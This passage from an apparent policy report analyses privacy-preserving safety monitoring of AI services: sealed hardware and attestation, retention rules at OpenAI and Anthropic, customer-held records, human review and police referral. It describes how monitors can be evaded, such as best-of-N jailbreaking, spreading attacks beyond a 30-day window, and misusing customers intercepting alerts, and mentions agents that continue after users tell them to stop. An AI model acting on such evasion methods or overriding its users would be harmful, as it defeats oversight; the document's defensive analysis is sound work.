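When the trial began, OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the participating customers, the price or a launch date, according to *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A customer therefore can't yet tell from public documents whether the safety classifiers run in the same sealed environment as the model.

| System | What it seals | Safety checks | What outsiders can verify |
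|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | Requests too demanding for an Apple device | A filter could refuse a request, but Apple can't readily trace the sender | Published software, a public log and a test copy of the server |
| Private AI Compute | Requests from some Pixel features | As with Apple | Attestation, and an outside firm's review |
| Private Inference | Business customers' prompts and answers | A companion system sends limited signals. Where it runs is undisclosed | Attestation is promised, but the design is unpublished |

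Google Cloud, which now resells OpenAI's models, plans to add confidential computing for them, according to Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026). In a job advertisement, OpenAI also mentions private inference and storage for ChatGPT, and says users' data should stay private "even from OpenAI".

A service that processes conversations in sealed hardware without storing them has no chats to give a court. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* mentions the copyright lawsuit in which a court made OpenAI produce 20 million user chats. Sealed hardware would not have prevented this if OpenAI had kept readable copies elsewhere.

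### What the hospital still has to trust

Anyone relying on sealed hardware has to trust the chip maker first, because the rest of the chain of trust depends on its signature. Someone who extracts a chip's signing key can pass off an ordinary, unprotected machine as a sealed one. In October 2025, a group from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract attestation keys from Intel's sealed environments. They used these keys to undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips as well. On AMD's hardware, they recovered signing keys belonging to software running inside the sealed environment, but not the chip's own attestation key. A few weeks earlier, some of the same researchers and a separate European group had each published an attack on an older type of memory.

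Intel and AMD replied that their products do not promise to prevent attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. That is a fair description of the products, but the provider and its data centre have that access. Confidential computing therefore gives the hospital strong protection against a curious employee, a hacker who gets in over the network, or careless logging, but weaker protection against a data centre operator who is determined to cheat. Apple's ledger of machines and its second vendor address part of this problem.

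Smaller services depend on the same few manufacturers. *Startups bet on encrypted AI to win over privacy-wary users* (Jones, 2025) describes a service from the startup NEAR AI that encrypts prompts before they leave the user's machine. Its customers still have to rely on Nvidia's and Intel's hardware.

The published code can also contain mistakes. In 2026 a researcher at the security company Sentry found a flaw in the program that sets up a Private Cloud Compute server when it starts. Somebody who controlled the server's configuration could place files on it with full administrator rights and send its internal reports to their own machine. The function that should have checked the configuration was empty in Apple's published source code. An attacker would already need a good deal of access, but insiders have that access, and the system is supposed to keep them out. The researcher found the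 flaw with Apple's own research tools, which is a good argument for publishing them. Apple recorded the flaw publicly and paid him $150,000.

Companies decide how much of their code to publish. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review of Apple's announcement, warned that outside checks are only as good as the code Apple releases. Tinfoil (2025), which has a commercial interest because it sells private AI services, argued that a private ChatGPT would require OpenAI to open its infrastructure code to auditors and users. Model weights are even harder to check because a provider won't publish those of its best model. The hospital can confirm that the weights file hasn't changed since yesterday, but not what it contains.

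If the provider updates its classifier every week, the hospital faces 52 new measurements a year. It can approve each one, which few hospitals have the staff for, or accept whatever the provider signs, including bad updates. A public log of all versions is a reasonable compromise. It doesn't stop a bad update, but it keeps the provider from secretly giving one customer a special version that copies that customer's prompts. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists updates as an open problem, along with incidents, appeals and where the trusted part of the system ends.

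### Attestation does not show that the monitor is good

Attestation proves which code ran, but not that the code works well. Suppose nurses from Portugal use a system whose classifier learned from examples written mostly by native English speakers, and the classifier flags messages with mistakes typical of Portuguese speakers five times as often as others. The nurses would get most of the false alarms, even though the measurement matches the published one and the signature is valid. A classifier that misses nearly every real attack would pass the same check.

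Someone has to test the classifier on examples, as with any other monitor. In a hypothetical test, an auditor gives it 2,000 harmless messages written by native speakers and 2,000 written by Portuguese nurses, and it flags 4 of the first set and 20 of the second. Without attestation, the provider could fix only the auditor's copy and keep the old version in service. Attestation lets the hospital check that the version reading its messages is the one the auditor tested. This may be attestation's most useful contribution to safety monitoring, but it only works if an auditor does the testing.

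Sealed processing also makes appeals difficult. If the provider suspends the radiographer's account because of a sealed classifier's signal, nobody at the provider can read her sessions to see whether the classifier was wrong. The hospital has to keep a readable copy of the sessions or accept the decision.

### Computing on encrypted text

Two mathematical techniques would remove the need to trust a chip. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply numbers while they are still encrypted, so the provider could run its model on the hospital's prompt without being able to read the prompt or the answer. Neural networks consist largely of additions and multiplications, but they also use other functions that the software has to approximate. Each operation also adds a little error, which takes a lot of computation to remove. In *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* (Zhang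 et al., 2025), running BERT, a small language model from 2018, took 37 seconds on graphics processors, compared with the usual few thousandths of a second. Homomorphic encryption also makes safety monitoring harder, because the classifier's result is encrypted too and only the customer has the key, so an attacker would not pass the result on to the provider.

Secure multi-party computation divides the data among several computers so that none of them learns anything alone. To hide the number 7, for example, it might give one computer 12 and another −5. Each computer can add its shares by itself, but multiplying requires them to exchange messages, and a language model does billions of multiplications for each word. *PUMA* (Dong et al., 2023) reported that three cooperating servers took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, a model far smaller than today's best. At that speed,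 a discharge letter of 300 tokens would take 25 hours. Newer systems are probably faster, but still much slower than ordinary processing. The protection also fails if two of the three companies running the servers combine their data, so the hospital would have to trust them not to.

Sealed hardware is much faster than the two mathematical techniques. Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured Nvidia's H100 chip and found that confidential computing slowed most typical language model requests by less than about 7%. Because of this difference in speed, companies are choosing sealed hardware despite its weaknesses, and the mathematical techniques are for now better suited to small tasks, such as comparing lists of known attackers between companies.

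### How outsiders can question data they never receive

Regulators and researchers usually have to choose between a copy of the data, which exposes the people in it, and the company's own summary, which they can't check. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source privacy software, offers a third option, which would work as follows for the hospital's log.

1. The hospital puts the log on a server and publishes an artificial version with the same columns but invented contents.
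2. A regulator writes a program and tries it out on the artificial version.
3. The hospital reads the program to make sure that it doesn't copy out individual records.
4. The program runs on the real log, and the regulator receives only the result.

These auditors choose their own calculation, whereas the auditors from Imperial College London worked from summaries that Anthropic had already produced. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two uses of OpenMined's software. The first was for the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online terrorist content that New Zealand and France started after the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch. Outside researchers used the software to study how LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion recommend content.

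The second involved the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The institute didn't want to reveal its test questions, and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its model. Sealed hardware can take in both, run the test and release only the score. The partners tried this with a small open model and public biology questions as stand-ins. The trial shows that the procedure works, but not yet that either side would trust it with real secrets.

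The company still has a lot of power because it approves each program and supplies the data. It could refuse programs that might embarrass it unless the law requires it to answer. Attestation can confirm which program ran on which file, but not that the file is complete, so the company could leave out conversations from its worst week. The regulator can check for this by comparing the number of conversations in the file with customers' bills. The system should also limit overlapping questions or add noise to the results, so that comparing answers doesn't reveal personal data.

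### Reports from the people affected

People who are harmed can also report it, which requires no access to logs. The UK's medicines regulator has run the Yellow Card scheme since the 1960s. Patients and staff use it to report side effects of medicines and problems with medical devices, including software. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act can complain to a national authority.

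Such reports can reveal harm that never shows up in a log, such as what happened to a patient after taking the wrong dose. The person reporting also decides what to disclose, although she may mention other people. But most harm goes unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of side effects from medicines and found that typically 94% of cases were never reported. If that held for the hospital's assistant and bad advice harmed 50 kidney patients, the regulator would learn of three.

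AI probably makes this worse, because the patient gets her prescription from a doctor and has no reason to suspect that an assistant suggested the dose. The hospital could tell patients when an assistant helped with their treatment and give them a number to call. Reports and private audits work well together. Three similar complaints wouldn't show how common a fault is, but the auditor would know from them what to look for in the log.

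### Sealed hardware in the four hospital cases

Sealing the model's environment does not by itself prevent the leak, because the agent sends the spreadsheet out of that environment to the conversion site, which can read it. A monitor inside the environment could check each outgoing file for patient numbers and stop the upload without anyone at the provider learning whose numbers they were. The hospital could run its gateway the same way. The patients might never find out about the leak, so nobody could count on them to report it.

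Sealed hardware handles the attack spread over forty sessions better than any of the earlier techniques. The provider could store each account's sessions encrypted and release the key only to an attested monitor, which would analyze all forty together and report "suspected attack tool, high" with the account code. No person would read the honest radiographer's questions. But this requires keeping old sessions, which Apple's design rules out, and a monitor capable of recognizing the attack from the combined questions.

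The auditors' method is well suited to measuring the decline in dose advice. The provider could send the hospital a program that compares doses with the reference table and returns four numbers: the number of excessive doses and the total, before and after the update. The pharmacists would still have to supply a correct table, because a wrong one would make the results useless.

A sealed classifier could read the porter's threat as soon as he sent it. If it gave the provider only a category and a severity, the provider's staff would learn only that a customer's employee had made a violent threat and how severe it was. The hospital needs the full alert, so the sealed environment should encrypt it with the hospital's key and send it to the duty officer. The colleague might report the porter herself if he has frightened her before, but she can't report a message she has never seen.

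## Who keeps the records, and what the provider learns from them

A sealed monitor can examine forty sessions together only if somebody has kept the earlier ones. Until 2026, a business using a leading AI model usually had to choose whether the provider kept its conversations for some weeks or not at all. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced another option, in which the customer stores the conversations and the provider's software searches them for misuse.

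### What zero data retention leaves out

Retention means keeping logs for a set time after the system has answered. Under zero data retention, a provider promises not to store prompts and answers after processing them. Providers offer this only to customers they have approved, and the promise has exceptions.

OpenAI scans the images and files that customers submit for child abuse material. If the classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for a person to check, even under zero data retention, because US law requires the company to report apparent abuse material. A hospital doctor's photograph of a rash on a child's body might set off the classifier, and someone outside the hospital would then look at it.

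OpenAI's zero data retention covers only prompts and answers, so the company can still keep account details, billing data and usage statistics. It removes only the customer's content from the abuse-monitoring logs, so a label such as "suspected attack" may be kept even when the conversation that caused it is not.

Some features can't work without storage. Saved conversations, uploaded files and the sessions of agents that run on OpenAI's servers stay there until the customer deletes them, regardless of any retention agreement. To answer faster, OpenAI may also keep numbers that the model computed from a prompt, in encrypted form, for up to 24 hours.

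### Four promises that are easy to confuse

Companies make four separate promises about customers' text: that they won't train models on it, that they won't store it, that their staff can't read it, and that their software can't read it. A company can keep any one of them without keeping the others. It could train on a conversation and then delete it, or store it for years in a form that no employee can open.

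| Arrangement | Does the provider train on the text? | Does it store the text? | Can its staff read it? | Does its software read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default for developers | Only if the customer agrees | Up to 30 days, sometimes longer | Yes, in some cases | Yes |
| Zero data retention | Only if the customer agrees | No, with the exceptions above | No, with the exceptions above | Yes, when the request arrives |
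| Customer-held records with automated monitoring | No | No, the customer does | No | Yes, when the request arrives and again later |

Under the default, OpenAI may also send samples of flagged text to outside moderation firms.

Every arrangement in the table exposes the text to the provider's software, because the model is software and has to process the prompt. Even with Private Inference, the model processes the text inside the sealed chip. Customers therefore need to know what the software may pass on, and to whom. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, criticises both companies for leaving this unclear. Customers who hear that employees can't see their data may conclude that the company's systems can't either.

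### Why a monitor has to remember something

Both companies justify their new systems with an argument that also applies to the radiographer's stolen login. An attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, and a monitor that keeps no record of earlier requests can't connect them.

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation that Anthropic reported in September, which targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

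The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the monitor has to remember text, that the provider has to hold the memory, or that a person has to read it. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a report on a Chinese trade site, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research agrees that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something. He adds that security teams have worked with derived indicators for a generation, and that the difficulty is checking them.

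Detecting best-of-N jailbreaking takes the least memory. An attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If a filter blocks each variation with 99.5% probability, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%. But the attacker also gets nearly 300 refusals, and counting refusals per account would reveal this without storing any text.

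The attack with the radiographer's login produces no refusals, so counting refusals would miss it. For each account, a classifier could instead keep a checklist of ten skills an intruder needs, such as mapping a network or hiding from antivirus software, and tick each skill that comes up in a session. An ordinary IT worker's account might have two or three skills ticked in a month, and the radiographer's stolen account might have nine.

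| What the monitor keeps | Does it reveal the forty-session attack? | Can it answer a question that nobody thought of at the time? | What would a thief learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of refusals | No | No | Little |
| Checklist of skills | Probably, if the list is good | No | Which subjects an account asked about |
| Embeddings (lists of numbers for each session's meaning) | Perhaps | Partly | Possibly some of the text |
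| Full text | Probably, if the monitor is good | Yes | Everything |

The best reason to keep text is that the provider can ask new questions of it later. If security researchers discover a new technique in October, a provider that has kept a month of text can search it for earlier uses, while one that kept only checklists can only look for uses from that day on. Text also lets the radiographer show that a flag was wrong.

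A company can justify keeping signals longer than text. If the attacker runs forty sessions over eight weeks, a 30-day store of text never holds more than about 21 of them, but a six-month store of checklists holds all forty. Some providers already keep only signals for at least part of their service. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* explains that the company keeps violation flags and conversation numbers from its chat safeguards, but not the content the safeguards examined. For the hospital, the best design is probably the one in its impact assessment, which keeps text for a month and signals for six.

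### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention of prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable 5 generally, with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos 5 only to approved partners.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as reasons for requiring data retention. The company later added stolen customer logins, which are hard to notice without a record of normal behaviour. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic was already keeping, but businesses with zero data retention had to give it up for any workspace that used the new models. For customers who used Claude through Amazon's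 or Google's cloud, the data was stored there instead of at Anthropic.

As with consumer conversations, no employee could read the stored text by default. A few approved reviewers could open a conversation, for example after an automated flag, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each view. Software deleted the text after 30 days unless it was part of a flagged case or the law required Anthropic to keep it. According to the DeepLearning.AI analysis, Anthropic's general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years.

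Customers objected anyway. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR. This overstates the law, since the GDPR has no general ban on a processor storing data for 30 days, but the practical obstacles were real. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business that lets a new company store its data has to notify its own customers and update its contracts. Some businesses also work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

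The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because its secret test questions would have ended up in Anthropic's logs.

In a company report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar rule.

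### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention for its most capable models, and previewed Private Safety Processing as the way to do so. If the hospital used Private Safety Processing, it would work as follows.

1. The hospital sets up storage that it controls and meets OpenAI's technical requirements.
2. Classifiers check each request on its own, as they already do under zero data retention.
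3. The prompts and answers stay in the hospital's storage.
4. OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together and look for patterns, including agents that continue after a user has told them to stop.
5. If the systems find a risk, the hospital receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
6. OpenAI uses this safety signal to decide whether to act against the account.
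7. The hospital investigates with its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations.

OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By late November, its developer website listed Private Safety Processing as an available retention setting and referred customers to a white paper and a set-up guide. The table shows how each setting affects abuse monitoring.

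| Setting | What OpenAI keeps for abuse monitoring | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Prompts, answers and classifier results, usually for up to 30 days | Software and, in some cases, people |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | No text, but features may still store conversations in order to work | People, for suspected child abuse images |
| Zero Data Retention | No text, and the main text services also stop saving answers | People, for suspected child abuse images |
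| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | No text, because the customer stores it | Software, in the customer's storage |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted text on OpenAI's servers | Software, and people only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Text that classifiers flag as a possible violation | Software and people |

Customers don't always choose Private Retention or Safety Retention themselves. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models from particular customers after telling them in writing. It may then keep their text under Private Retention. It can also impose Safety Retention, which allows human review, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

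OpenAI's approach therefore differs less from Anthropic's rule than the August announcement suggested. Anthropic required retention from every business that used certain models, while OpenAI can require it from any business it has doubts about. OpenAI's approach exposes far fewer people's text, but a hospital that has promised its patients zero data retention should plan for the possibility that OpenAI will send a letter withdrawing it.

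### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. In the meantime, it let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention, and in November it extended the temporary offer to Fable 5.2. This is hard to reconcile with the June rule. If Anthropic could go months without storing these customers' text, it either trusted them more than others or considered the added risk tolerable for a while. It kept the classifiers that check each request and reserved the right to end the arrangement.

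The beta works like this for a hospital that uses Claude.

1. The hospital provides storage in its own account with Amazon or Google. It sets the encryption keys and the access rules, and keeps a log of who opens what.
2. A nurse sends a request, and classifiers check it as before.
3. Software writes an encrypted safety record to the hospital's storage and deletes the temporary copies. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning.
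4. Anthropic's software scans the stored records for patterns. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the scans would be occasional and take 15 minutes. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, stolen logins, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.
5. If the software finds a pattern, it creates a Safety Case. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, lists its contents as the category of harm, the status of the case and the numbers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or answers.
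6. The hospital's security team collects the case, reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic gets its own alert and some monitoring metadata but can't open the text.

On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in its systems. Anthropic would need the cloud company's help or a flaw in those systems to take text out secretly.

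Anthropic moved the requirement to customers, who still have to keep the text for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that retention by Anthropic is still the default for all these models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. If a business does nothing, Anthropic or the business's cloud provider stores its conversations.

Exame reports that a customer's own staff can't read the safety records directly, because software stores them in a protected format. A hospital's security team has to review the flagged transcripts, though, so the hospital probably needs its own readable log and a way to match it to the transcript numbers. The system covers only requests through Anthropic's main developer interface, and doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs, or sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. OpenAI's hosted agents aren't eligible for zero data retention either.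 Both companies mention agents as a reason for cross-session monitoring, but customers can't yet use hosted agents with these protections.

### What holding the key means

Both companies let customers control the encryption keys, but this doesn't lock the provider out. OpenAI's existing product for customer-held keys, Enterprise Key Management, shows why. It is separate from Private Safety Processing, but any system in which the provider's software has to read encrypted text has the same problem.

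1. OpenAI generates a data key, which encrypts the customer's text.
2. The customer's own key service holds a master key, which encrypts the data key. The master key never leaves that service.
3. When OpenAI's software needs the text, it asks the key service to decrypt the data key. The service checks that the software has permission and can log the request.
4. The software decrypts the text and uses it.

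The customer can add restrictions, but OpenAI requires that it remain able to encrypt and decrypt with the service. The hospital's control is therefore limited to seeing each use of the key and stopping all further use. If it withdrew permission, the provider, the safety monitor and any thief who had copied the stored text could no longer read it. The provider would then presumably have to stop serving the hospital, or serve it without any memory of earlier sessions.

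### Trusting the software and its criteria

The provider's software still reads everything, which was the main objection in DeepLearning.AI's early September analysis. OpenAI and Anthropic answer that only automated systems have access, that staff can't see the text, and that they won't train models on it. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's promise also covers training classifiers. Customers can't easily check these promises. Tetali, the OpenAI engineer, argues in his conference talk that encryption and attestation give stronger guarantees than policy alone. Customers could reasonably ask both companies for an attested monitor and a list of every field that leaves it. OpenAI's category and severity fields leave little room for a name or a diagnosis, but "monitoring metadata" could mean almost anything.

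By early September, neither company had disclosed how its software identifies attacks. Anthropic has named broad targets, such as offensive cyber capabilities. Publishing the exact rules would help attackers avoid them, so some secrecy is justified. But the hospital's computer staff test its defences, and their questions would look much like an intruder's, so they need to know how to register such work in advance. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* also found little detail in the August preview on how OpenAI would handle false positives. Publishing error rates would help customers without helping attackers much.

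The same September analysis found no published independent audit of either design. Anthropic says it developed its system with more than 100 customers, including security chiefs of the largest US banks, and Abdullahi reports that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated it in private testing. These companies had good reason to check where their data went but less reason to measure how many attacks the monitor misses, and nobody has published such a figure. With the provider's agreement, the hospital's staff could test the monitor themselves by running a harmless imitation of the forty-session attack from a test account and seeing whether a Safety Case arrives.

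### Moving the investigation to the customer

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says that regulated firms now have to staff the alert queue themselves. Gogia also thinks zero retention only moves the work of investigating elsewhere. Anthropic replies that many customers, especially in regulated industries, asked to have their own people review flags because those people already have the training and clearance to see the material.

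For a bank with a large security department, that is a good answer. But suppose the hospital has 1,500 accounts and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 each day (both figures are invented). The security team would get 45 false alarms a month and, at 20 minutes each, spend 15 hours on them. Storing the text would cost much less than that staff time. At 50 KB each, 6,000 conversations a day come to 9 GB a month, which costs less than a dollar a month to store at ordinary cloud prices.

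The bigger weakness is that the customer may be the one misusing the system. Customer-held records work well when the customer and the provider both want to stop the misuse, as with a stolen login or an agent that breaks into a database. But if a criminal group sets up a company and becomes a customer, its members, posing as the company's security team, receive the Safety Case, learn that the monitor has flagged something, and can falsely report that all is well. The provider, which has only the alert, can suspend the account but can't read the conversations to identify the victims.

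OpenAI and Anthropic reduce this risk by offering their systems only to customers they consider eligible, and OpenAI also has the right to impose Safety Retention. This is sensible, but it makes the strongest privacy protection depend on the provider's opinion of the customer. New and small companies will probably find that protection harder to get.

Consumers don't get zero data retention. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that it never applied to the Free, Plus, Go and Pro versions of ChatGPT, and that their settings stay the same. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic's June policy also continues for subscribers outside its enterprise arrangements.

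Monitoring designed for businesses is hard to extend to consumers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump has no cloud account to hold the records and no security team to review alerts, so if the monitor flagged her, the alert would go to her. In a consumer version, the provider would need to store the records under a key that only the user's device and a sealed monitor could use, and perhaps an independent body would need to hear appeals. Until a company builds such a system, people who tell chatbots about their illnesses will have weaker protection than banks, although earlier studies of chat logs suggest that they disclose at least as much.

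Customer-held records could still end up in court. According to the DeepLearning.AI analysis, neither company has addressed whether a lawsuit against the provider could extend to those records.

### Customer-held records in the four hospital cases

Both systems are meant to catch attacks like the one through the radiographer's login. The monitor can compare sessions over 30 days, and stolen logins are among the things Anthropic looks for. Under the Safety Case, the hospital would receive the ID numbers of the suspicious transcripts, so two named people could open those without reading the radiographer's own questions. But an attacker who knew about the 30 days could spread the attack over a longer period, and one who had stolen an administrator's login might read the alert before the security team did. The hospital should therefore send alerts to a system that the assistant's administrators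 can't change.

The monitor may not detect the leak, because the clerk's agent didn't break into anything and uploading a file to a conversion site resembles normal work. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the monitor may not cover its sessions at all. The hospital's own records still show exactly which patients were in the spreadsheet. A hospital that had zero data retention and kept no log would have to reconstruct the list from the appointment system.

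Neither system checks whether dose advice has become worse, and the provider will find the decline harder to notice when customers hold the records. A provider that stores conversations can compare answers before and after an update across thousands of hospitals. Under the new arrangements, it receives signals about misuse but not about quality, so it will learn of the fault only if the hospital's pharmacists report it. The contract should name someone at the provider to receive the pharmacists' monthly counts.

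The classifier that checks each request could catch the porter's threat, because detecting it requires no memory of earlier sessions. Whether it does depends on its categories, and those Anthropic has named cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen logins. If OpenAI's system had a category for violence, OpenAI would learn that somebody at the hospital had made a serious threat, and the hospital would receive the full alert. The duty officer could then look up the porter and warn his colleague. Neither company has published a full list of categories, so the hospital should run its own threat classifier on prompts before they leave the building.

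## When a person reads the conversation

When a classifier flags a message like the porter's, a person has to judge whether he means it. At the large AI companies, this is often the first time a stranger reads a user's words and can link them to a name. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, close the account or start a process that ends with a call to the police. Because real threats are rare, most people whose conversations reviewers read have not threatened anyone.

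### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a ChatGPT conversation can reach the police.

1. Software scans conversations with classifiers, other AI models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. Users can report content too, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).
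2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange and the conversation around it, and considers any relevant pattern in the account's behaviour over time.
3. If the user has broken the rules seriously enough, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones.
4. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and rate the risk against set criteria. Mental health experts help with difficult cases.
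5. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

Reviewing one flagged message can expose much more than that message. Companies keep human reviewers because software misjudges intent. Anthropic argues that even as automated review improves, a person can still clear false alarms, for example by recognising that a flagged message is a scene from a crime novel.

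CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that when users threaten to harm only themselves, ChatGPT directs them to helplines and OpenAI, citing their privacy, does not automatically refer them to the police. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of acute distress without showing them the conversation.

### The published thresholds

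Police normally need legal authority to get a user's data. OpenAI's US company requires a warrant or its equivalent before giving US police the text of conversations, and at least a subpoena for details such as a name or email address (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also requires valid legal process. Both companies make an exception for emergencies and may also contact the police without being asked. The table compares their wording.

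| Company | Situation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Contacting the police unasked | An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI "may" refer the case. |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Contacting the police unasked | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others. OpenAI notifies the police. |
| OpenAI | Answering an emergency request | Danger of death or serious physical injury, and the data is necessary to prevent it |
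| Anthropic | Answering an emergency request | An emergency that may result in imminent physical harm or death, which quick disclosure may avert |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Disclosure to the police in general | A good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property |

The first row comes from Al-Sibai, a journalist who reported on OpenAI's original announcement. The last row comes from Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. That row is the broadest of the five because the harm need not be imminent and property damage is enough.

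An officer who makes an emergency request to OpenAI must explain why there is no time to get a warrant and how the data would avert the danger. When OpenAI contacts law enforcement first, its own staff decide whether there is an emergency.

### Ten threats in ten million conversations

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a week, and 10 of those conversations contain a real threat. Suppose also that a classifier catches 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations. It would flag about 10 real threats and 10,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

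At ten minutes per flag, review would take about 1,670 hours, or 42 full-time reviewers. A second filter, such as a larger language model that reads only the flagged conversations, would reduce the work. Suppose this filter keeps 95% of the real threats and 2% of the false alarms, and a reviewer then keeps 90% of the remaining threats and 5% of the remaining false alarms.

| Stage | Real threats left | Harmless conversations left | Share that are real |
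|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the classifier | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| After the second filter | 9.4 | 200 | 1 in 22 |
| After the human reviewer | 8.5 | 10 | 46% |

The reviewers now need only 35 hours. But even with a good second filter and careful reviewers, more than half of the people reported to the police have not threatened anyone.

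The second filter helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If 2,000 of the 10,000 false alarms are crime fiction and the second filter also mistakes all of it for threats, 2,160 harmless conversations reach the reviewers instead of 200. The company could train the second filter on the reviewers' past decisions, but it would have to keep some of the conversations to do so.

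The arithmetic also matters for proportionality. With the second filter available, showing 10,000 harmless conversations to reviewers is hard to defend as necessary under the GDPR. The company could object that the second filter misses one threat every two weeks. Somebody has to decide whether catching that threat justifies a stranger reading another 19,600 private conversations. Many people would accept this to catch a planned mass shooting, but few would accept it to catch a threat to smash a window.

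The 99% in the example is also nearly impossible to measure on real traffic. To find missed threats, someone would have to read conversations the classifier did not flag, and a random sample of 10,000 of those would have only about a one in 10,000 chance of containing one. Companies have to test on examples written for the purpose instead, or learn of a missed threat after someone has carried it out.

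Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). About one appeal in ten succeeded, up from 3% in the previous half-year, for which the January 2026 edition lists 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. These bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so the figures don't show how often threat detection is wrong. The reversals also leave out people who were banned by mistake and never appealed. Still, Anthropic acknowledged an average of over 200 wrong bans a day.

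### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia, Canada. She shot her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
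| June 2025 | Software flags conversations about gun violence. Staff review them and OpenAI bans the account. |
| 10 February 2026 | The shooting. OpenAI contacts the Canadian police afterwards. |
| Late February | OpenAI says its current rules would have required it to report the account. |
| 10 March | The family of a badly wounded 12-year-old girl announces a lawsuit. |
| 10 June | The federal government introduces Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. |
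| Early September | Witnesses announce 30 more lawsuits after mediation fails. |
| 21 September | British Columbia sues OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. |

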